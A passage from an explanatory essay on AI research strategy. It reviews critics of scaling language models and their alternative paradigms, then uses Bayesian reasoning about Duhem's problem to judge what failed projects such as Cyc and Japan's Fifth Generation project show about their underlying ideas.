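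His more distinctive claim is that a network should predict a summary of a scene rather than every detail. A model that predicts video in full has to guess every pixel of the next frame. In a film of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict where each leaf will be, but training still penalizes the network for getting the leaves wrong. In LeCun's design, one network turns the scene into a list of numbers, and a second network predicts the list for a later moment. The lists can leave out the leaves and keep the fact that the tree stays where it is. The designers must also prevent the first network from producing the same list for every scene, which would make prediction perfect but useless.

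The second network can also take an action as an input. A robot could then compare the predicted results of pushing a glass left or right and choose the push whose result is closest to its goal. EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, quotes AMI's plan to build systems that predict "how actions lead to consequences" and use the predictions to plan. Smith (2025) lists persistent memory as another aim.

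LeCun and his colleagues at Meta had an early success with this design in June 2025. They trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video and then on under 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan movements for robot arms that picked up and placed objects in laboratories absent from its training data. But the first-step argument applies to LeCun's design too. Moving a cup requires planning a few seconds ahead, while a journey or a building project requires plans at several levels of detail, which LeCun describes as an unsolved problem.

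### Sutton's learning from experience

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, objects that language models stop learning once developers fix their weights and release them. If a user tells a model that a supplier closes on Fridays, the model can use that fact while it remains in the prompt, but its weights do not change. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, Sutton argued that such models imitate what people say and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether they were right. He wants a system that acts, predicts what will happen, observes the result and adjusts itself for as long as it runs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), which he wrote with David Silver of DeepMind, predicts that AI systems will come to learn mainly this way.

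Reinforcement learning already gives language models some of this, but mostly before release and on tasks developers have prepared. Supporters of scaling can also reply that long prompts and saved notes may be good enough for most jobs.

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues found that networks gradually lost the ability to learn as they were trained on thousands of small image-sorting tasks, one after another. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the sequence to 77% by the 2,000th task. The group could prevent this by continually resetting a small number of little-used units to random weights. This is good evidence that the standard training method lacks something needed for continued learning, at least in networks of the size they tested. It also suggests that a fairly small change could supply what is missing.

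### Chollet and Sutskever on learning from few examples

François Chollet, creator of the deep learning library Keras, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can make a system skilled by giving it enough data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

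In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first, with even more practice. He said they generalise far worse than people. They do well on difficult tests, yet when asked to fix a bug, a model may introduce a second bug and then bring back the first while fixing the second.

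As a remedy, Chollet proposes combining neural networks with a search through short programs. Given a new problem, the system would look for a program that explains the few examples available. A network would suggest which programs to try first, to limit the combinatorial explosion that made older search programs fail. In January 2025 he announced a company, Ndea, to work on this. Chollet has said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise new tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for machines. His benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles that people find easy and that each follow an unfamiliar rule. Systems built on language models have made large gains on it.

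Sutskever is less specific. He divided recent history into an age of research up to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a return to research, now with very large computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do. When Patel asked how to make machines generalise as people do, Sutskever said he had ideas but could not discuss them freely. Outsiders can't test unpublished ideas, and he runs Safe Superintelligence, a company whose appeal to investors depends on research mattering more than scale.

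### Marcus's symbols and rules

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued since the 1990s that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules. In an early experiment supporting this view, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it output 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every training example, so training had set the weights of the unit for that digit to keep it off. A person who sees the same examples usually works out that the output is the same as the input, a rule that holds for any number. A symbolic program can store that rule directly, with a variable in place of the number.

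More varied training data would have fixed this network, but Marcus claims that some cases will always fall outside the data, and that a system which only learns from examples will be unreliable on them. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that "pure scaling" had already failed. The company xAI had used 15 times as much compute for its model Grok 3 as for Grok 2, but Grok 3 still made mistakes in mathematics and spelling and could not label the parts of a bicycle. He accepted that scaling may be part of the solution, but thought a reliable system would probably need new ideas.

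Marcus's examples describe systems of February 2025, and one model's mistakes are little evidence about what its successors will do. He also cited the failure of a wearable AI gadget, which could have had many causes. His general argument is better than these examples. He says LeCun was among those who publicly ridiculed it in 2022, when he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall".

Whether today's systems lack symbols has become harder to decide, because many language models can write a short program, run it and use the result. Marcus wrote in July 2025 that this supported his view, because the software that runs the program manipulates symbols by explicit rules. A supporter of scaling would say that the model has learned to use a tool, much as a person uses a calculator. The two sides agree about how the system works but disagree about whether the tool counts as part of the approach.

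### The AAAI survey

These researchers are prominent, but four or five people may not be typical of the field. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of its community. Fortune (2025) reported that over three-quarters of respondents thought "scaling up current approaches" was unlikely to produce AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* gives the figure as 76%, combining "unlikely" and "very unlikely" answers.

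According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part in the survey. About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were from North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other systems with bodies, so the 76% may also come from far fewer than 475 people.

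The answers to the reasoning questions gave Marcus some support. Only about 260 people answered these questions, and 61.8% of them (about 160) said human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques used to be symbolic.

The survey shows that doubts about scaling were common among researchers in early 2025, but it is much weaker evidence that the doubts are right. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models, and left respondents to decide what still counts as scaling. Most of them worked outside the companies that train the largest models, so they had less to gain from scaling but also knew less about unpublished results. Majority opinion was also wrong about neural networks in the 1990s. The 76% who agreed that something is missing may disagree about what it is, so the figure does not favour LeCun's proposal over Sutton's or Chollet's.

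### Goertzel's cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who leads an AGI project called OpenCog, disagrees with the usual assumption that a system missing one component will do fairly well if it has most of the others. He thinks general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", which he describes in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) as several mental processes helping one another past the points where each would get stuck.

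Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, give a deliberately simple example in which human-level intelligence needs ten components. A system with eight might be badly impaired, and one with six might be able to do hardly anything.

They offer no formula, but multiplication produces a similar effect. Suppose a system has ten parts, each scored from 0 to 1 for quality. Its ability might be the average of the scores if the parts work independently, but closer to their product if each part depends on all the others.

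| Quality of every part | Ability if parts work independently | Ability if every part depends on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the last column, a project that has raised every part to 0.7 still has almost no results. If it runs out of money then, observers will probably conclude that the idea was wrong.

Goertzel and Wigmore also assume that a part is harder to build if it must cooperate with many others than if it is designed to work alone. They call this stronger assumption "tricky" cognitive synergy. For any particular test, someone can therefore write a simple specialised program that beats the unfinished general system. They conclude that AGI developers should not worry too much about producing impressive results along the way.

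This is a reason not to treat a poor early result as proof of failure, but it applies equally to bad designs. Suppose that with six of its ten parts built, a sound design would look weak 95% of the time and an unsound one 99% of the time. A weak result is then only 1.04 times as probable if the design is unsound, so it is almost no evidence either way. The supporters also have no evidence for their design at that stage. Finishing the system would not settle the matter either, because if it still performs badly with all ten parts, they can say that it needed an eleventh.

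Goertzel and Wigmore recognised the problem and wrote that they would welcome a good measure of partial progress. They considered candidates such as making coffee in an unfamiliar house, answering questions about a story and learning a video game from experience. Some researchers thought that only a system well on the way to AGI could pass such tests, while others expected that narrow programs could too. Language models can now answer questions about stories. Some people conclude that these models are well on the way to AGI, and others that narrow programs can pass the test.

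A reader of their post suggested the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text. Goertzel replied that small improvements would come from adjusting existing methods, that dramatic ones would be extremely hard, and that there might be no feasible progress in between. The better a program predicts text, the more it can compress the text, so his reply was close to a forecast about the loss of language models. That loss has since fallen smoothly, although the prize counts the size of the program and so excludes large models. Even if language models have only found a better way to game the test, as Goertzel could argue, they have made the steady progress he doubted was possible.

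Goertzel has accepted some intermediate goals. IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute, has published his conjecture that combining symbolic and other components in the right design could give "robust childlike intelligence". This goal fits his theory, because a child has all the parts in a less developed form. He also helped to write *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), a roadmap with a practical goal for measuring progress. But Goertzel (2014) still considered measures of partial progress more controversial than measures of final success.

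His definition also suggests a smaller test with only two components. Researchers could run them separately and then together, to see whether the pair solves problems that neither can solve alone. Repeated failures would be a good reason to doubt the design, though a positive result would not show that ten such components make a mind.

### How large a change, and how soon

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander disputes the common inference that AGI is far away because language models lack something. He grants for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, meaning a basic change of method, and asks how big the change must be. He expects AGI to use neural networks and probably deep learning. LeCun, for example, rejects language models but still works within deep learning, so on his view the necessary change may be no larger than the invention of the transformer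 in 2017.

To estimate how long such a change would take, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which we should expect to wait about as long again as we have waited already. If we are equally likely to be at any point in the gap between two advances, and the last one came *T* years ago, the chance that the next arrives within *t* years is

*t* / (*T* + *t*)

The chance is 50% when *t* equals *T*, and 25% when *t* is a third of *T*.

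| Last change of that size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5 years | 16 years |
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 20 years | 59 years |

Alexander concludes from the first two rows that even people who think language models can't become AGI should see a 25% chance of the necessary advance within three to five years. His rule gives a much longer wait for a deeper change, as the last row shows. A critic who thinks the field went wrong before deep learning therefore has no reason to accept his short estimate.

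Lindy's Law estimates when the next advance as important as the transformer will come, but that advance may not supply the missing component, or several components may be missing. The law is also only a way to guess when we know almost nothing except how long we have waited.

Alexander expects little delay once the missing component is discovered, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers they would need. This assumes that the new method will suit those computers, but Hooker's hardware lottery is a reason to think it might not. Alexander also argues that when scaling language models stops producing gains, companies will turn to new paradigms and progress will continue at about the same rate. That has happened before, but critics such as Sutton would say the industry is neglecting the alternatives in the meantime.

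### Money for the alternatives

Some supporters of alternative methods now have a great deal of funding, though until recently they could say that language models received nearly all the money. Yann LeCun's startup AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026), and investors valued it at $3.5 billion before the new money. The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs* called this Europe's largest seed round and said the company was starting with about a dozen employees.

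Fei-Fei Li, who had earlier led the creation of the ImageNet collection, founded World Labs to build models of three-dimensional space. The company raised $1 billion in February 2026. In September the chip company AMD agreed to buy it for about $8.2 billion in stock, though regulators still had to approve the sale (Tom's Hardware, *AMD acquires AI legend Fei-Fei Li's World Labs for $8.2 billion*). Odyssey, a third company that simulates the physical world, raised $310 million at a valuation of $1.45 billion (Dotson, 2026, *Odyssey raises $310M at $1.45B valuation to transform AI model simulation*). Its backers include Amazon and the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD (The Irish Times, 2026, *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world*).

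The three funding rounds come to about $2.3 billion, less than 0.5% of the half-trillion dollars that Marcus estimates people have invested in scaling. But a new idea may not need equal funding for a fair first test. Sutskever pointed out that the 2012 ImageNet network ran on two GPUs and that the original transformer experiments used no more than 64. A billion dollars buys far more computing power than that, but not enough to train and run the largest models for long.

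The money is also unevenly spread, since all three companies work on models of the physical world. World Labs' first commercial product generates 3D scenes, which is quite different from LeCun's plan for machines that reason and act. Funding World Labs also does little to test Sutton's proposal or Marcus's. Investors' enthusiasm doesn't show that the ideas are right, especially when investors such as Nvidia and AMD sell chips to whoever succeeds.

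Failure would now be stronger evidence against LeCun's idea, at least. AMI's supporters could not easily blame a lack of money or a very slow computer, as Rosenblatt's could, but they could still say that it needed more time. Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, a Saudi newspaper report citing TechCrunch, describes AMI as still in the research stage, with no product plans or timetable disclosed.

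## How to tell whether the idea or the resources failed

If AMI fails, its supporters can blame something other than LeCun's idea, because a project succeeds only if its idea is sound, its resources are sufficient and its staff do the work competently. Failure shows that at least one of these conditions was not met, but not which one.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem described the general difficulty in 1906. To predict a planet's position from Newton's theory of gravity, astronomers also need the masses of the Sun and the other planets, and they have to assume that they know about every large body nearby. If the planet turns up somewhere else, either the theory or one of these extra assumptions, which philosophers call auxiliary hypotheses, must be wrong. Worrall, a philosopher of science, notes that Duhem explained this about thirty years before Karl Popper argued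 that scientific theories must be open to refutation.

In the 1840s, Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course, and found Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also strayed from the predictions, so some astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Nobody found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity. Gershman (2019) points out that auxiliary hypotheses added to save a theory can shield it from refutation, but can also lead to discoveries such as Neptune.

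AI researchers who say a failed project needed a faster computer are also adding an auxiliary hypothesis. They were right about neural networks. To judge whether they are right about another project, we need to know roughly how probable each explanation was before the project failed.

### How probability shares out the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling proposed a way to do this with Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. His method has four steps:

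1. Give the main theory and each auxiliary hypothesis a probability before the test.
2. List every combination of true and false hypotheses, and judge how probable the observed result would be under each.
3. Multiply each combination's starting probability by that figure. Any combination that rules out the result drops to zero.
4. Add up the combinations in which the theory is true, and divide by the total for all combinations. Do the same for each auxiliary hypothesis.

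Dorling's paper, one of two test cases in Critical Rationalism's *The Duhem Problem* (2018), applied this to the Moon. In 1853 John Couch Adams found that Newton's theory explained only about half of a slow acceleration in the Moon's motion, assuming that tides didn't affect that motion. Dorling gave Newton's theory a starting probability of 0.9 and the assumption about tides 0.6. After Adams's result, the theory stayed at about 0.9 and the assumption fell to 0.003. The assumption fell so far because tides could easily explain the mismatch, while explaining it without them required a different theory of gravity that happened to give the observed figure, and nobody had one.

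Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, worked through more cases and argued that probability theory puts rational constraints on how scientists should change their beliefs. Michael Strevens proposed a simpler calculation in 2001. It uses only the fact that the theory and the auxiliary hypotheses can't all be true, and it ignores everything else about the result. For an AI project it becomes

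P(sound, after failure) = P(sound) × (1 − *r*) / (1 − *r* × P(sound))

where P(sound) is the probability that the idea is sound and *r* is the probability that everything else the project needed was in place.

### A failed project

Call an idea sound if it would succeed with enough resources, and suppose that a particular idea has a 0.3 chance of being sound. Leave competence aside for now. If the project's resources were probably short, with only a 0.2 chance of being enough, there are three possibilities:

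- The idea is sound and the resources are enough: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The project succeeds.
- The idea is sound but the resources are short: 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The project fails.
- The idea is unsound: 0.7. The project fails on any machine.

Failure rules out the first possibility. The chance that the idea is sound is now 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.7), or about 0.26, only slightly below the original 0.3. If the resources had instead had a 0.9 chance of being enough, the probability of the second possibility would be 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, and the chance that the idea is sound would fall to 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04.

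| Chance that resources were enough | Sound after failure, starting from 0.3 | Sound after failure, starting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.004 | 0.04 |

The last column is for a supporter who was much more confident at the start. A failure on a weak machine leaves the supporter and the doubter as far apart as before, which may be why disputes about old AI projects last so long. A well-resourced failure halves the gap, and a very well-resourced one nearly closes it.

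The staff's competence matters in the same way as resources. If there was a 0.9 chance of enough resources and a 0.8 chance that the staff would do the work well, *r* is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Failure then lowers the probability that the idea is sound to 0.11 instead of 0.04.

Several failures can tell us no more than one if they share a cause. Suppose five projects test the idea, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of having enough resources. If all five fail, the probability that the idea works falls from 0.3 to 0.12. But if all five use the same kind of computer, so that either all of them have enough computing power or none do, five failures lower the probability only to 0.26, the same as one failure would. According to Moravec, AI researchers spent thirty years on machines that ran at about one MIPS. If he was right that this was far too slow, the many failures of those years should count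 as little more than one.

The way a project fails is also evidence. Dorling's calculation can take it into account, whereas Strevens's formula leaves it out. *The Quine-Duhem Thesis*, a paper that compares the two, prefers Dorling's. Suppose that 80% of projects with a sound idea but too few resources would still be improving when the money ran out, compared with only 40% of projects with an unsound idea. Take the weak-machine case again. If the project was still improving at the end, the probability that the idea is sound rises from 0.3 at the start to 0.41, even though the project failed. If the results had gone flat, it falls to 0.10.

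In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo argued that calculations of this kind do not solve the problem of which hypothesis to blame. She thinks scientists often do solve it, by testing the auxiliary hypotheses separately. According to Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, she called Dorling's version of the task a "Homework Problem". Her objection is serious, because the probabilities are people's opinions. After a failure, a supporter can decide that the resources had only a 0.2 chance of being enough, and the formula will then lower the idea's probability only slightly.

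But the calculation does show that researchers should look for separate evidence about whether the resources were enough, because almost everything in the table depends on the chance that they were. McCarthy's challenge to Moravec to process a single picture, however long it took, was such a test, because a slow computer could not explain a failure.

### A successful test

Early successes need the same treatment. Call an approach general if it would lead to general intelligence, and suppose that a new approach has a 0.05 chance of being general. A general approach has a 0.9 chance of passing some test. If half of all non-general approaches would pass too, then a pass raises the chance to

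(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.045 / 0.52

or about 0.09. If only 5% of non-general approaches would pass, the second term in the denominator falls to 0.0475, and a pass raises the chance to about 0.49.

People who watch a demonstration rarely know how many other approaches could do the same task, but they can sometimes find evidence. Lenat's program Eurisko won its first war-game tournament in 1981. By Lenat's account, his opponent in the final had brought a fleet of much the same design, with heavy armour, low agility and few large weapons. A person had found the same weakness in the rules, which makes it more likely that a narrow program could have found it too. Eurisko's win is therefore weaker evidence of general ability.

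The result of 0.49 depends on the starting probability of 0.05. Someone who started at 0.005 would reach only 0.08 after the approach passed the same test. Passing one hard test can make an unlikely claim worth investigating, but several different tests are needed to make it probable.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

So far each project has had a known chance of having enough resources. For a goal such as general intelligence, people may not know within a factor of a billion how much would be enough. Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for the Global Priorities Project, studied how to estimate the chance of success on such problems, including building an economical fusion reactor, settling Goldbach's conjecture and producing a machine superintelligence. One of his simple models assumes that each order of magnitude of difficulty is equally likely, so a problem is as likely to need between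 10 and 100 units of work as between 1,000 and 10,000.

Suppose an idea has a 0.5 chance of being sound and, if it is, the compute it needs is equally likely to fall in any of 20 orders of magnitude. Researchers have tried the first 8 without success. The probability of this failure is 12/20, or 0.6, if the idea is sound and 1 if it is not. The chance that the idea is sound is now (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.375. If it is sound, the compute it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the 12 remaining orders, so the chance of success in the next two is 0.375 × 2/12, or about 0.06.

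| Orders of magnitude that have failed | Chance that the idea is sound | Chance that the next two bring success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.375 | 0.06 |
| 14 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 18 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The two columns move in opposite directions because each failure makes the idea less likely to be sound, but also leaves fewer orders of magnitude of compute in which a sound idea could succeed. Supporters who look only at the next step will therefore find it slightly more promising each time. They should also consider the compute required, because trying the next two orders of magnitude takes 100 times as much as the largest attempt so far.

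The calculation assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in each of the 20 orders of magnitude. Cotton-Barratt warns that such a distribution can't be flat everywhere, because the probabilities wouldn't add up to one. Someone has to choose a lowest and a highest plausible amount, and the answer depends heavily on the highest. If the range had covered only 12 orders, the same 8 failures would leave a 0.25 probability that the idea can work and a 0.125 probability of success within the next two orders. With a range of 40 orders, those probabilities would be 0.44 and less than 0.03.

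An even spread also assumes that we know nothing about the work. Cotton-Barratt describes a task with one part of unknown difficulty and a repetitive, predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work. The total is at least 1,000 and may well be only a little more, because the unknown part could turn out to be easy. Entering knowledge into a computer by hand looks like a task with a large routine part, so people could estimate in advance how much work it would take, and one project did.

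### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 at a research consortium that American companies had formed in response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. His earlier programs, AM and Eurisko, had both stopped making new discoveries. Lenat concluded that such programs stall because they lack the common sense people use when they get stuck, and he decided to encode it by hand.

Lenat's plan for Cyc had three stages. Staff would first write down everyday knowledge in a logical language until Cyc knew enough to understand ordinary text. Cyc would then learn by reading and by talking to people. Once it had caught up with human knowledge, it would do its own experiments. Lenat compared the first stage to priming a pump, because each new fact would make the next one easier to add, until Cyc could continue without help.

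Two of Cyc's early test sentences were "Napoleon died in 1821. Wellington was greatly saddened." Understanding them required facts about death, dates and war, and about why a general might mourn an enemy. Such facts are hard to collect because people never state them. Cyc once inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it was melted, because the staff had entered that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but not that a statue has to keep its shape.

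Cyc is unusually useful as a test because Lenat made forecasts. In 1986 he estimated that it would take at least 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. Later forecasts said when it would begin to learn for itself:

| Date | Lenat's forecast or claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Cyc would have about 10 million facts by 1994 or 1995, and would then learn more easily by reading than from its staff | It had about 1 million assertions in 1995 |
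| 1995 | Language understanding and machine learning would come within about ten years | Staff were still entering knowledge in 2005 |
| 2001 | Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007, about as many as a typical person knows | It had about 15 million in 2015 |
| 2015 | The pump was 95% primed | Cyc still did not learn by reading on its own |

Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was "moving toward the transition point" at which it could support language understanding and learning. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc was ready for commercial use, and Lenat spoke of its "doneness". According to a history of the project quoted in Tsai's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Cyc took about $200 million and 2,000 person-years to reach about 30 million assertions, but the breakthrough that Lenat had repeatedly predicted never came.

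Cyc therefore received as much labour as its founder's higher estimate required. It also passed the 10 million facts at which he had expected it to start reading, and it had about thirty times the million facts that Minsky once thought great intelligence would need. If these figures mean there was a 0.9 chance that Cyc had enough resources, its failure lowers the probability that the idea was right from 0.3 to 0.04.

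Cyc's development also counts against the idea. If Cyc had nearly enough knowledge to start acquiring more by itself, new knowledge should have become very cheap to add. The cost of an assertion did fall, from about $5 between 1990 and 2010 to about 70 cents after 2015, but by then much of the new material consisted of rules for particular businesses, which are easier to write down than common sense. Reasoning also got harder as Cyc grew, because a program with more facts has more combinations to consider. The staff wrote over 1,000 specialised reasoning modules to keep it fast. In 2010 they switched off the most general one, after finding that the system ran faster without it.

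Cyc's defenders can also point to shortages. Lenat said in 2005 that perhaps half of Cyc's funding pushed it in the direction it needed to go, because the company had to take whatever contracts it could get. If so, the effort spent on the original goal was closer to 1,000 person-years than 2,000. Cyc's 30 million assertions are also less than a third of the 100 million that Lenat attributed to a typical person. But at the later price per assertion, adding the other 70 million would cost about $50 million, a twentieth of what investors put into AMI in March 2026. So lack of money explains less here than it did for Rosenblatt, unless general knowledge still costs far more to enter than business rules.

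Poor execution is a better excuse for Cyc's failure. The company kept most of Cyc's knowledge and all of its central code private, and it never entered Cyc in a public benchmark. Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who are sympathetic to symbolic AI, complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc could do. So outsiders can't tell whether the knowledge was wrong, the reasoning was too slow, or the language software was too weak to read text.

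Cyc's defenders say that it was useful and that its idea is still needed. According to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, its clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic. Lenat claimed that 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in the system before that project began, which would be good evidence that general knowledge can carry over between jobs. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, called Lenat the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. PlanetKR's *Douglas B. Lenat* quotes Marcus as saying that Lenat "never completely succeeded" but showed at least part of the way. Shortly before he died in 2023, Lenat proposed, in a paper with Marcus, combining a system like Cyc with language models to make the models more trustworthy.

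That proposal may be right, but it differs from Lenat's 1984 claim because Cyc would now be one part of a larger system, and another part would do the reading. In 1995 Lenat asked whether Cyc was necessary and said the question would be settled empirically. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) quotes the question and treats it as still open. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against the forecast that hand-written knowledge would grow into a mind by itself, but much weaker evidence against using such knowledge to check another system's answers.

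### The Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. According to the Los Angeles Times article *'Fifth-Generation Computer' Makes U.S. Debut* (1989), the announced goal was a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands. The work took place at ICOT, a new research institute in Tokyo, and ended in 1992, apart from a final year of evaluation and improvement.

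ICOT based its computers on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the machine looks for a proof. Given the facts that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the machine can prove that Aiko is Chie's grandparent. A harder question may have thousands of possible lines of proof. ICOT planned to speed up the search by having many processors explore different lines at the same time.

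According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and had a staff of around 100 young engineers. The IPSJ Computer Museum gives nearly the same cost and says that ICOT, which ran the project, produced five models of its parallel inference machine, including one with 512 processors and another with 256. The museum calls the system the fastest and largest of its kind in the world. ICOT also developed programming languages for these machines. Boston Global Forum's *Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* (2025) credits the project with a significant contribution to concurrent logic programming, in which many parts of a logic program run at once, but calls it a commercial failure. When ICOT showed its results in the United States in 1989, American experts admired the machine, but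 it had advanced AI less than they had expected.

ICOT therefore built the hardware but not the machine that thinks and talks. This has several possible explanations, which have different consequences for the idea.

One explanation is that ICOT's project was ahead of its time, as the Boston Global Forum page puts it. If that means the computers were too slow, the same programs should do much better on later ones. Ordinary computers have since become far faster than ICOT's, and nobody has used logic programming to build the machine announced in 1982. Few people have tried, though, which weakens this as evidence against the explanation.

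Another explanation is that ICOT chose the wrong kind of hardware. Companies were improving ordinary processors so quickly in the 1980s that a specialised machine could lose its advantage soon after its designers finished it. This would explain the commercial failure but not the lack of a machine that could hold a conversation, since researchers could have moved the same programs to the faster processors.

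A third possibility is that the project never seriously attempted its announced goal. ICOT chose to concentrate on languages and programming methods, with special hardware to support them. The Los Angeles Times described the original plan as a multibillion-dollar effort comparable to the Moon landing, while Ishikawa's total is well under half a billion. If so, the project could have met most of its working targets and we would still have learned little about whether logic can produce intelligence. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, called the plan "as relevant today as it was in 1982" and considered the making of it the most valuable part of the project. His praise for the planning doesn't show whether the idea behind the plan was sound.

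Alternatively, the idea may have been wrong, because slow inference was never the main obstacle. Parallel processors do little against combinatorial explosion. With ten options at each step, 512 processors let a program look fewer than three steps further ahead than one processor can in the same time, even if they divide the work perfectly. A machine that reasons quickly also needs knowledge to reason about, and ICOT's machines lacked the kind of large store of common sense that Lenat was trying to build.

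This last explanation, together with ICOT's decision to narrow its goal, seems to fit best. The project had plenty of inference speed by the standards of its day but little knowledge, so its failure is good evidence that speed alone was not enough. It is weaker evidence on whether speed and knowledge together would have been enough. Cyc is a closer test of that, because by 2016 it had millions of assertions and could run on ordinary servers faster than ICOT's machines, but it still did not learn by reading.

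### When "it needed more" cannot be wrong

After any failure, a supporter can say that the project needed ten times the resources. In the example with 20 orders of magnitude, each failed order lowered the chance that the idea was sound, and after the twentieth it would have been zero. Failures could rule the idea out only because the range had an upper limit. If supporters extend the range by one order after every failure, they always have 12 orders left and never have to give up. No possible result could then count against the claim that more resources would be enough.

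The claim that an idea failed for lack of resources can be true even if its supporters can't say exactly how much it needs. Neural networks did need far more compute and data, although even Hinton could not settle on how much more. It would be unreasonable to abandon an idea because of that uncertainty.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested a more useful standard. He judged a research programme by whether changes to it led to new predictions, and called it degenerating if they only explained away failures afterwards. The astronomers who proposed Neptune predicted where it would be found. Similarly, a supporter who wants ten times the compute can predict how much it will improve the results. Kaplan's curves provided such predictions for the loss of language models. The forecasts for Cyc gave dates and numbers of assertions, but nobody published a measure of how well it could read at each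 size, so outsiders could not tell whether it was making progress.

Supporters can prevent the excuse by committing themselves before the result is known. A useful commitment would include:

- the core idea, in enough detail to settle which later changes would make it a different approach
- an amount of each main resource, and the probability that this amount is enough
- a result that outsiders can check, and a date for it
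- an intermediate measure, with the improvement they expect from each increase in resources
- the conclusion they will draw if the result does not come.

The estimated probability that the resources are enough matters most, because the calculation for a failed project depends on it. Many supporters would like to give a high estimate when they ask for money and a lower one after a failure, but stating the estimate in advance stops them from changing it. If they say 0.9, a failure lowers the probability that the idea is right from 0.3 to 0.04. If they say 0.2, they keep most of their belief in the idea after a failure, but they have also told their funders that the project will probably fail.

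Lenat's 1991 forecast met about half of this standard. He named an amount, 10 million facts, and said what should follow. But he didn't include a public reading test or say what to conclude if Cyc passed 10 million facts and still could not learn by itself. When that happened, he could describe the pump as 95% primed, and nobody outside the company could check that claim.

Critics also need to name a result that would change their minds, or they can dismiss each success as easily as supporters can excuse each failure. Funders are well placed to ask both sides for such statements before they pay. AMI has disclosed no timetable, so its investors' billion dollars will test LeCun's idea much more clearly if he says beforehand what the money should be enough to achieve.

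## Whether small experiments show which methods will do best at large scale

Funders and researchers usually have to choose between methods before anyone can afford to run them at full size, so they try a small version of each and put the money into the one that does best. This is sensible if the ranking stays the same as compute grows. If it changes, the winner's early success was misleading, and people may reject the other method as a bad idea when it only lacked compute.

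### How two methods can swap places

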